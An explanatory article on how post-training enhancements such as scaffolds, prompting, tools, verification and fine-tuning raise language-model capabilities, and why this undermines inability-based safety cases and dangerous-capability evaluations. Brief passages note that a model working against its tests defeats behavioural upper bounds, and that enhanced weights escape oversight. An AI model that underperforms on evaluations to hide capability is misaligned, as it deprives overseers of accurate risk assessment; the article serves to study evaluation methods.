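# Whether AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining, and what this means for safety evaluations

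## Why a test score depends on more than the trained model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. A developer makes one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, on a very large body of writing. After this training, the same model scores higher on many tests when someone gives it a web browser, a better program to run in, more computation for each task, or a little extra training. These gains matter for safety because developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release and rely on the results afterwards. They therefore need to know how large the gains are and when an old safety result stops holding for a model whose weights have hardly changed.

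Pre-training, the large first training run, is expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) cites an estimate of around $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually costs a small fraction of that. Davidson and colleagues call any technique that improves a model after its initial development, including fine-tuning, a "post-training enhancement". Most of the enhancements they surveyed raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

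### One model and one task, scored twice

In an invented example, a web shop's program for calculating delivery dates crashes on orders placed on 29 February, and the task is to repair it. An evaluator will grade the repair with hidden tests, which check that leap-day orders now get a date and that ordinary orders still do.

She first tests the model without any tools. She pastes in the bug report and the file where the crash occurs, then grades the model's single answer. The patch is sensible, but it fails the hidden tests because a second file contains the same faulty calculation, and the model could not open the shop's other files or run anything.

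Next she puts the same model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and a working loop. This scaffold provides a terminal. It runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the model's input, until the model indicates that it has finished or uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write on one task. The model now searches the shop's files, runs the shop's own tests, patches the first file, reruns the tests, finds the second failure and fixes that too. The evaluator runs ten such sessions and submits the patch that passes the most of the shop's own tests. This time the patch passes the hidden tests, although the model's weights are unchanged.

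The second score took more inference compute, the computation used when a model is running. If the single answer took 800 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and each session took 40,000, she used five hundred times as much compute for the second score as for the first.

Repeated attempts alone can raise a model's score considerably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, defines pass@k as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in *k* attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 89% when *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10. A model's average score on one try doesn't show how much more tries would help. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% with one try or ten, while a model with an even chance on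 every task goes from 50% to 99.9%. Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Tests do that for code, but many other kinds of work have no check that is as easy.

Evaluators need different measures of success depending on what they are worried about. A company with an automated booking service needs every attempt to succeed, and a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Someone attempting harm may need only one success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes average performance from the upper bound of what a system can achieve. It argues that the upper bound matters because what is possible only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

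Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in an evaluation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists much the same techniques as the example: better prompts, access to a command line, several candidate answers and an agent scaffold. It warns that evaluators who skip them may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish.

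### Five types of enhancement, and who can apply them

Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five types, and the examples below are theirs. The access each type needs depends on which part of the system it affects.

| Type | What changes | Example | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The outside programs a model can call | Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | A customer, if a description in the prompt is enough; otherwise whoever can fine-tune |
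| Prompting | The text that goes in | Chain of thought: a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers | Any customer |
| Scaffolding | The program around the model | AutoGPT, a loop in which GPT-4 writes sub-tasks, ranks them, stores them and carries them out | Any customer who can program |
| Solution choice | How many answers the model produces, and which one counts | A "verifier" rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem and submits the best | A customer, for a simple majority vote; whoever can fine-tune, for a trained verifier |
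| Data | The material for fine-tuning | A model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones | The developer, anyone holding open weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service |

The types overlap. In the web-shop case, the terminal is a tool, the loop is scaffolding, and picking one of the ten patches is solution choice. Some scaffolds also let a model do things for which no bare-model score exists. Voyager, one of the agents in the review, plays Minecraft by writing small programs and saving them to a library for reuse, but a model that can only return text could not play the game.

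The developer can apply all five types of enhancement, and so can anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, modify and run. A customer who reaches the model through an API, the developer's paid connection, can change the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts, but can fine-tune only if the developer offers that. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can analyse what goes in and out of the API and cut off a risky enhancement. Nobody can do this for weights already on someone else's machines, and enhancing them would use too little compute to be detected under rules aimed at large training runs.

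### The inability argument and the bound it needs

In January 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the reasoning behind most model releases up to then: if an AI cannot do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced systems, calls this an inability argument and compares it to trusting that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. (A control argument would be that the robber is in jail.)

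The paper breaks the argument into six steps. First, evaluators identify the ways users or AI systems could cause unacceptable harm. Second, they design safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful task. Third, the model fails the proxy tasks even after being fine-tuned on them. Fourth, fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability. Fifth, the model will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. Sixth, the evaluators are about as good as users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

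Post-training enhancements cause the most difficulty for the fifth step, which concerns the future. A sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would require a developer to show that the system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used".

The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Write *s*(*M*, *e*) for the score of model *M* under a set-up *e*, meaning one particular combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget and fine-tuning. Let *E*(*t*) be all the set-ups that people can reach at time *t*. What matters for safety is the best of them:

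*C*(*t*) = max *s*(*M*, *e*), over all *e* in *E*(*t*).

An inability argument requires *C*(*t*) to stay below a capability threshold *T* for as long as the model is in use, where *T* is the level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. The evaluator has tried a handful of set-ups, and the best score so far is *B*. Apart from chance and grading errors, *B* cannot exceed *C*(*t*), and the difference between them is the elicitation gap. As people invent techniques, *E*(*t*) grows and *C*(*t*) rises or stays the same, even if the model does not change. Once *C*(*t*) reaches *T*, the inability argument fails, even though *B* has not changed.

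So a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but the safety argument needs an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argue this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Success proves that the model has the ability, at least for tasks like the one in the test, but failure is weak evidence that it doesn't, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best the model can do. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of one kind of task in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded on 71% of those tasks with a single attempt at each, and on all of them with several attempts.

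The problem is worse if the model works against the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a system's capabilities unless the system cooperates.

A test score is logically always a lower bound on what a model can do, but a safety decision rarely requires knowing the maximum over every conceivable set-up. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for human misuse, evaluators need only elicit more capability than attackers can. They consider this possible in principle but say current evaluations very probably fall short of it. AISI likewise adapts its elicitation to the skill, expertise and computing power of different malicious actors. Evaluators may also have methods that most attackers lack. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses prompting or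 scaffolding a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and fine-tuning on the particular dangerous task. A claim of inability is also easier to support when the model is far from dangerous. *Safety Cases* gives GPT-2, a weak early model, as an example of one unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says that even there, later scaffolding advances are hard to rule out entirely, and concludes that an inability argument needs a large margin of safety. A failed test therefore seems to support a claim of inability to the extent that the elicitation was strong and the model fell well short, and the support weakens with time.

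Few people expected the inability argument to last for the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones on safeguards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail within the year. Developers can no longer use the argument for a given ability once they concede that the model has that ability, but they still use it when they report that a model is below a threshold.

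### Three things a higher score can mean

Suppose a score on a dangerous-capability test rises from 20% to 60% with no new pre-training. Whether the model has become more capable depends on what "capable" means, and *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that evaluators routinely treat scores as measurements of capability without defining the word. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They count only the trained function as the model, so the scaffold is a background condition, like the light in an eye test. On that view, the rise from 20% to 60% has at least three possible explanations.

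Better elicitation may have revealed an ability that was already in the weights. There is direct evidence that this happens. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap under study. So few parameters can hardly hold a new skill. Training them probably activates one the model learned in pre-training. *Bits That Count*, which looks at how much information a model takes in during training, similarly argues that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the ability is latent. If this is the explanation, an earlier low score taken as proof of inability was already misleading when the test was run.

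The parts added around a model may also supply the ability. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) and ran it on software in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The full pipeline found all nine. Without the handcrafted components, the same model found none by a strict check and two by a looser one, so reporting "nine out of nine" for the model would have been badly wrong. This was a single small target, and a full comparison would also run the added parts with a weaker model or with none. In such a case, an old result about the bare model can remain true while the system people use is dangerous. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds the harness should then be responsible for assessing that system.

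The remaining possibility is that the test itself is faulty. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so a competent agent can fail. It says that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. Fixing the task makes the score jump, though neither the model nor the scaffold has improved. A grader can also accept a shortcut that would be worthless in practice. The score then overstates what the model can do, so it is no longer a lower bound on the model's capability.

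An evaluator cannot tell from a total score which of the three caused a change. Mullen and Gunderman of Google write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) that developers new to this work often see a benchmark result shift by a few percentage points without knowing why. Measurement faults are the easiest of the three to check for, if the evaluator kept the full record of the earlier runs. She can regrade the old answers with the corrected tests, and if they now pass, the model could already do the task in those runs.

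## What the published literature implied when converted into training compute

Improvements measured on different tests are hard to compare. Ten extra percentage points on competition maths problems may reflect a very different amount of progress from ten on a general knowledge quiz, and some tests do not use percentages at all. Davidson and colleagues therefore used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a common unit for comparing enhancements from different studies. More training compute raises scores on a wide range of tasks fairly predictably, so they could ask how much more of it would have produced the same improvement as an enhancement. They call this increase in training compute the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

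They used results that others had published, with one paper for most enhancements, and ran no experiments of their own. This let them cover many techniques but limited them to the comparisons in those papers.

### How the conversion works

The definition of the CEG has four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *q* of a model with the same training compute, with the enhancement.
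3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *q*.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = *C*′ / *C*.

If a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without the prompt would take five times the training compute, the prompt has a CEG of 5. A CEG of 1 means no gain. The definition also requires compute-optimal training, in which the developer balances model size against the amount of training data to get the best performance for the compute.

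The third step is difficult because an exact answer requires a whole series of models of increasing size, and most papers test two or three. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train and still lost, then matching the enhanced model takes more than 20 times the compute, so the CEG is above 20. Without a still larger model to compare, the data give only a lower bound, and the true value could be 25 or 1,000.

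Toolformer, the small tool-using model, shows how the arithmetic goes. Its base model, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10^23. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so on those benchmarks

CEG > (3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20.

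The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 pieces of text of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 6 billion parameters, that makes about 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.1% of the compute already used to train GPT-J.

Toolformer's CEG ranges from about 1 to over 20, depending on the task. On general question answering, it beat OPT-66B, which was trained with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so its CEG was above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so its CEG was about 1.

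### What the review found

The table gives eight of the estimates from Davidson and colleagues. The one-time cost is the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of pre-training compute. The last column is the ratio of the compute needed to answer a question with the enhancement to the compute needed without it, so 1 means no increase.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
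|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval: the model looks up similar passages as it writes | Over 43 on one text-prediction test; almost no gain on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS: an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 |
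| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Verification with feedback on each reasoning step | About 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | About 0.001% | 1 |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned maths and science papers | Over 67 on two hard benchmarks; about 5 on two easier ones | About 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 in human raters' preferences; no gain on many language tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

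Davidson and colleagues put the typical CEG between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Enhancements with a higher CEG tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or each time someone used the model. LATS and verification need little or no training, but they multiply the compute needed for every answer.

These figures count only compute, not human labour. For the verifier trained with feedback on each step, people labelled 800,000 reasoning steps as right or wrong. At five seconds per label, that is over 1,100 hours of work for a technique that needs almost no compute. The figures also exclude the failed attempts that came before a published success.

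A CEG applies only to the tests used to measure it. Extra training compute makes a model better at most things, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute to decide which models to regulate, cites the review by Davidson and colleagues for the view that enhancements are unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues conclude that enhancements can cheaply produce improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Both claims can be true if the large gains are narrow, so that a model matches a much bigger one at maths problems but remains well behind it in general. That is only partly reassuring for safety, since some dangers may depend on a narrow skill.

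### Where the conversion breaks down

When the published data allowed no direct comparison, or when they wanted an exact figure, Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of the unenhanced models. The simplest curve assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, *b*. An enhancement that adds *d* points then has

CEG = 10^(*d*/*b*).

This conversion works tolerably well when the enhancement's gain is smaller than a measured gain from scaling. For the verifier with feedback on each step, the new feedback raised the score by 8 points, while a model with about 200 times more pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the feedback was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

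The conversion works badly when the gain goes well beyond the measured range. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require facts from several articles, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute, so *b* is 15. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold called ReAct, which gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the line runs through only two data points, and the compute figures for both models are outside estimates. A GPT-4 lead of 20 points would have given a CEG of about 90, and a lead of 10 points would have given about 8,000. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and use the programming result in their summary table instead.

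The most extreme estimates come from Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM models. The Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat the PaLM model with 540 billion on the two harder benchmarks. All the PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used 67 times as much compute, and the fine-tuning was worth more than that. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the fitted line implies that fine-tuning was equivalent to 1,700 times as much training compute. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, raises the figure to 1,200,000. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, the figure for fine-tuning and voting together is 6. The largest PaLM model used only 67 times as much compute as the smallest, so most of the 1,200,000 is extrapolation. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these values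 are implausibly high and that the straight line probably misdescribes how performance grows.

Estimates of the form "over 9" or "over 20" are true lower bounds only if the larger model used its compute efficiently, and often it didn't. PaLM-540B was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, and GPT-3 on 300 billion, or about 1.7 per parameter. A widely used recommendation, from a 2022 study of compute-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with the same compute could have trained a smaller model on more text and got a better score, so the enhanced models in these comparisons were measured against a weaker baseline than the definition requires. Toolformer's comparison has this problem too, and it also compares models from different families.

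Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought using a different set of models, which they expected to be less undertrained. At 52 billion parameters, seven of the eight benchmarks gave a CEG between 1.2 and 2, compared with over 9 in the original estimate. The eighth, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, gave 0.05, but this figure is meaningless because the larger model without chain of thought did worse than the smaller one. The new benchmarks also involved less maths and symbolic reasoning, where chain of thought helps most, so better training of the comparison models may explain only part of the drop.

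The CEG of over 10 for LATS on programming tasks depends on which baseline score is used for plain GPT-4. The estimate comes from GPT-3.5 with LATS beating plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. In March 2024, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) collected four published HumanEval scores for plain GPT-4 of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is clearly above the first three and about level with the fourth.

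The choice of tests can also inflate the estimates. People who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does well, and they have more reason to include a comparison with a larger model if their own model wins. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias by keeping the highest CEG from each benchmark unless they saw a specific reason to reject it. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from human raters' preferences, which are what its training optimised. Memory retrieval's 43 comes from a test whose text, as Lifland and colleagues point out, closely resembles passages in the training data.

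A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve performance on a task. If a model hardly improves with 200 times as much training compute, even a modest improvement from an enhancement gives a CEG above 200. In the extreme case where larger models do worse than smaller ones, the CEG is infinite. An evaluator who sees a CEG of 1,000 therefore has to check the scores to tell whether the enhancement was strong or scaling was weak.

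The conversion is impossible for some tasks, such as Voyager's Minecraft tasks, because a bare model has no score on them and so no value of *C*′ exists. Partly for this reason, and partly because the papers had too little data, Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many of the scaffolds they describe. Parsel, one of the scaffolds without an estimate, breaks a programming problem into functions, writes several versions of each and searches for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5% of a set of problems on which earlier systems solved at most 14.5%. The missing estimates matter for safety evaluations because many of the abilities that evaluators worry about involve acting over many steps with tools.

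Davidson and colleagues argue that the estimates are informative in aggregate, even though each one is noisy. Averaging cancels random errors, but it does not remove a bias that most of the estimates share. Undertrained comparison models, favourable benchmarks and the choice of the highest value all push the estimates upwards. A lower bound, however, understates the gain whenever the enhanced model would also have beaten a larger model. The review makes a strong case that cheap techniques often produced gains that would have been expensive to get from pre-training. The evidence for "typically 5 to 30" as a measurement is much weaker.

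### Why the gains should not be multiplied

Multiplying the CEGs of several enhancements can greatly overstate their combined effect. For example, the table's figures for Toolformer, chain of thought, verification and LATS multiply to 46,800, which would give GPT-3 the performance of a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 700 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and nobody has got close to that performance from GPT-3.

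Multiplying the gains together is misleading partly because they apply to different tasks. A calculator and a web browser, for example, help with different kinds of questions. When two enhancements help with the same task, they often correct the same mistakes. Chain of thought prevents some arithmetic slips, which leaves fewer for a verifier to catch. LATS already includes step-by-step reasoning and a way of choosing between candidates, so multiplying in its gain would count those gains twice. Inference costs can multiply too. Generating 100 candidate solutions with an agent that already needs 80 times the compute would be too expensive for most users.

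There is some evidence on how enhancements combine. AlphaCode's developers added six improvements, one after another, to a one-billion-parameter version of their competitive programming system. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several pre-training improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a CEG of 21.7, but the measured CEG of the combination was 7.9. The experiments involved no prompts, tools or scaffolds, so the shortfall may differ in size for those enhancements.

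On HotpotQA, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated a CEG of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,850 for the two combined, which is slightly more than the 1,600 that comes from multiplying the separate gains. They add that they may be misreading the published scores. In percentage points, the gains were 9, 39 and 49, so the combined gain was only one point more than the sum of the separate gains.

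Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, but had too few studies of combinations to measure them. They proposed running controlled experiments and finding out whether the total gain from any number of enhancements has a ceiling. A known ceiling would be very useful for safety because it would limit how much an old test result could understate a model's capabilities.

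### What researchers have estimated since

Lifland and colleagues studied how fast the total grows as part of their work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models. They were concerned with open-weight and stolen models, which outsiders can keep improving for years after release.

Their method relied heavily on judgement. They first scaled each CEG down to an imagined "average task". WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, got 20 for question answering, but they counted this for only two-fifths of the average task and entered 8. Chain of thought got 3, a compromise between the original estimate and the later, lower ones. They then discounted each technique for its overlap with earlier ones, and combined the five types of enhancement with a formula. With the totals for the five types in order of size, from *C*₀ down to *C*₄, the overall gain is

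*C*₀ × *C*₁^0.6 × *C*₂^0.36 × *C*₃^0.216 × *C*₄^0.13.

The formula raises each total to a power and multiplies the results. The largest total has an exponent of 1, and each later exponent is 0.6 times the one before. For October 2023, Lifland and colleagues had totals of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into about 45,000. Multiplying them without the discount would give about 860 million. The result therefore depends mostly on the discount, and they chose the 0.6 largely by intuition.

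Their trend line showed total CEG growing about tenfold a year, or between fourfold and fortyfold with other constants they considered defensible. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, with good reason. Newer enhancements also used more inference compute, so part of the trend reflects that extra compute. The developers of LATS told them that it needed about 168 times the usual inference compute on programming tasks, roughly double the review's estimate. As an example of a ceiling, they said that no enhancement could practically bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's CEG there below 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with a total CEG of 45,000 for the average task. They concluded that experiments were necessary, and that future work should mostly track raw performance and drop the conversion to training compute.

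Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and contributed to the 2023 review, applied the CEG to a newer technique in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). The technique, reasoning training, is fine-tuning that teaches a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, partly by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way.

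Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate the training compute needed to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model's probable base, GPT-4o. For o1 at its high setting, this gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth.

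The estimate covers longer answers as well as better training. Epoch AI tried to separate the two with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without an extended thinking mode. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, and found that training and extra thinking contributed about equally. If the total is tenfold, each is worth roughly a factor of three. But this doesn't fully separate the two, because even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

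Other parts of the calculation are guesswork too. OpenAI may have built o3, one of the reasoning models in the comparison, on a different base model from GPT-4o. The fitted curve also attributes improvements from better pre-training methods to extra compute, which could make the CEG of reasoning training look too small. The gain was notably broad compared with the 2023 estimates. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Two of the weaker cases were a creative writing test and a test of working out where someone took a photograph. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and that reasoning models do best on such tasks.

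### Whether the gains depend on scale

The estimates in the 2023 review come from models that are very small by today's standards. Whether they apply to current models depends on how the CEG changes as models grow. If it does change, the two ways of calculating it can give different results. The review calculates how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match the enhanced one. The alternative is to calculate how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the ordinary one. If an enhancement works well in a large model but barely at all in a smaller one, the first calculation might give 5 and the second 2 for the same technique.

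Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by treating the CEG as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A model using the new method and compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as a model using the old method and compute *C*. They trained small models of up to about 29 million parameters and compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one. Extending their curves to the compute developers were using in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. Most of the smaller changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size.

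These extrapolations are sensitive to the growth rates used. Carried forward to 2023, the total gain from all the improvements in their reconstruction is 3,360-fold. When they varied the difference between the two designs' growth rates by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

They also found that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of increasingly large transformers that all contain the same improvement, the CEG grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Estimates of how fast post-training gains grow, like the one by Lifland and colleagues, may have the same problem. A steep rise above a bare model from 2020 does not show that the latest model still has much room to improve.

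Gundlach and colleagues did not study reasoning training or scaffolds, although they say recent work on scaffolds could also have effects that depend on scale. Other papers have noted this kind of dependence without measuring it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the pace of progress by placing many benchmarks on a common scale, assumes an improvement is worth the same at every level of compute and leaves the alternative to future work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also models progress as a single multiplier. It accepts that the new finding implies a larger multiplier for models with more compute, but argues that its results would not change.

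The evidence for post-training enhancements is indirect and mixed. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more in the original experiments, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* also cites work in which some enhancements helped larger models more. But the review's second look at chain of thought found that its benefit did not noticeably increase between 52 and 175 billion parameters on seven of the eight benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues mention a remark by OpenAI that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had. Whether larger models gain more or less may well depend on the technique. If so, an evaluator cannot apply a CEG from a 2022 paper to a current model, even as a rough correction.

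### Whether enhancements still cost under 1% of training

The finding that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training now applies to only part of current practice. It still holds for most work done outside the large developers. A new prompt or scaffold needs no training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples still takes little compute compared with pre-training.

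The 1% figure no longer describes how developers produce their leading models, because they now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this stage took far more than 1% of the base model's pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1, an early open-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, from September 2025, attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. The review already included one method well above 1%, Minerva, which took about 10% of its base model's training compute.

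Who can afford an enhancement also depends on the amount of compute used in pre-training, which has grown. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One per cent of that is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3. At the review's estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, one per cent would cost about $500,000, which is affordable for many companies but not for most individuals.

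## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed

The simplest of the controlled experiments that Davidson and colleagues called for requires no training. An experimenter runs one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compares the scores. In the notation used for the inability argument, the result is *s*(*M*, *e*₂) − *s*(*M*, *e*₁).

### What the design isolates

*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares scaffolds on medical tasks while keeping the tasks, model version, serving software, time limit and random seeds the same. It counts prompts, tool formats, output limits and the rules for retrying and stopping as part of the scaffold.

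The design therefore measures the combined effect of everything in a scaffold. If one scaffold beats another by ten points, the difference cannot come from the weights, but it could come from the prompt, the tools, the retry rule or inference compute, since some scaffolds let a model work for longer.

Chance is a bigger problem than it may seem, because runs with tools are expensive and many experiments use few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models through four scaffolds on a small set of customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points, but the paper puts the noise from running each task only once at 13 points, so it presents the result as an estimate, not a test. It also cites a finding that one of the benchmark's official scaffolds contains worked examples that overlap with the test questions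 in another part of the benchmark, which can raise a score by supplying answers.

### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an early experiment of this kind. METR had advised developers to keep a safety margin for later enhancements, and it wanted a rough idea of how much a modest amount of extra work could add to a model's capabilities.

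METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth also had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so the fourth scaffold also involved a little training.

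The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including repairing servers, building small web services, estimating unknown quantities and answering hard science questions. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

GPT-4's base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the basic scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4, which had the same pre-training plus OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold, so this gain came from changing the weights. With METR's best tools and the reward model, the June release reached 38% without any change to the underlying model. The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold.

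METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before testing it. It also tentatively concluded that nobody can easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently tuned it to act as an agent.

The evidence for that second conclusion is weak. The last step, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. METR gives each score a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the gain would be 8 points plus or minus 8.5, or anywhere from no gain to about 16 points. The real interval may be narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks, but the data do not rule out a gain twice as large as the one METR measured.

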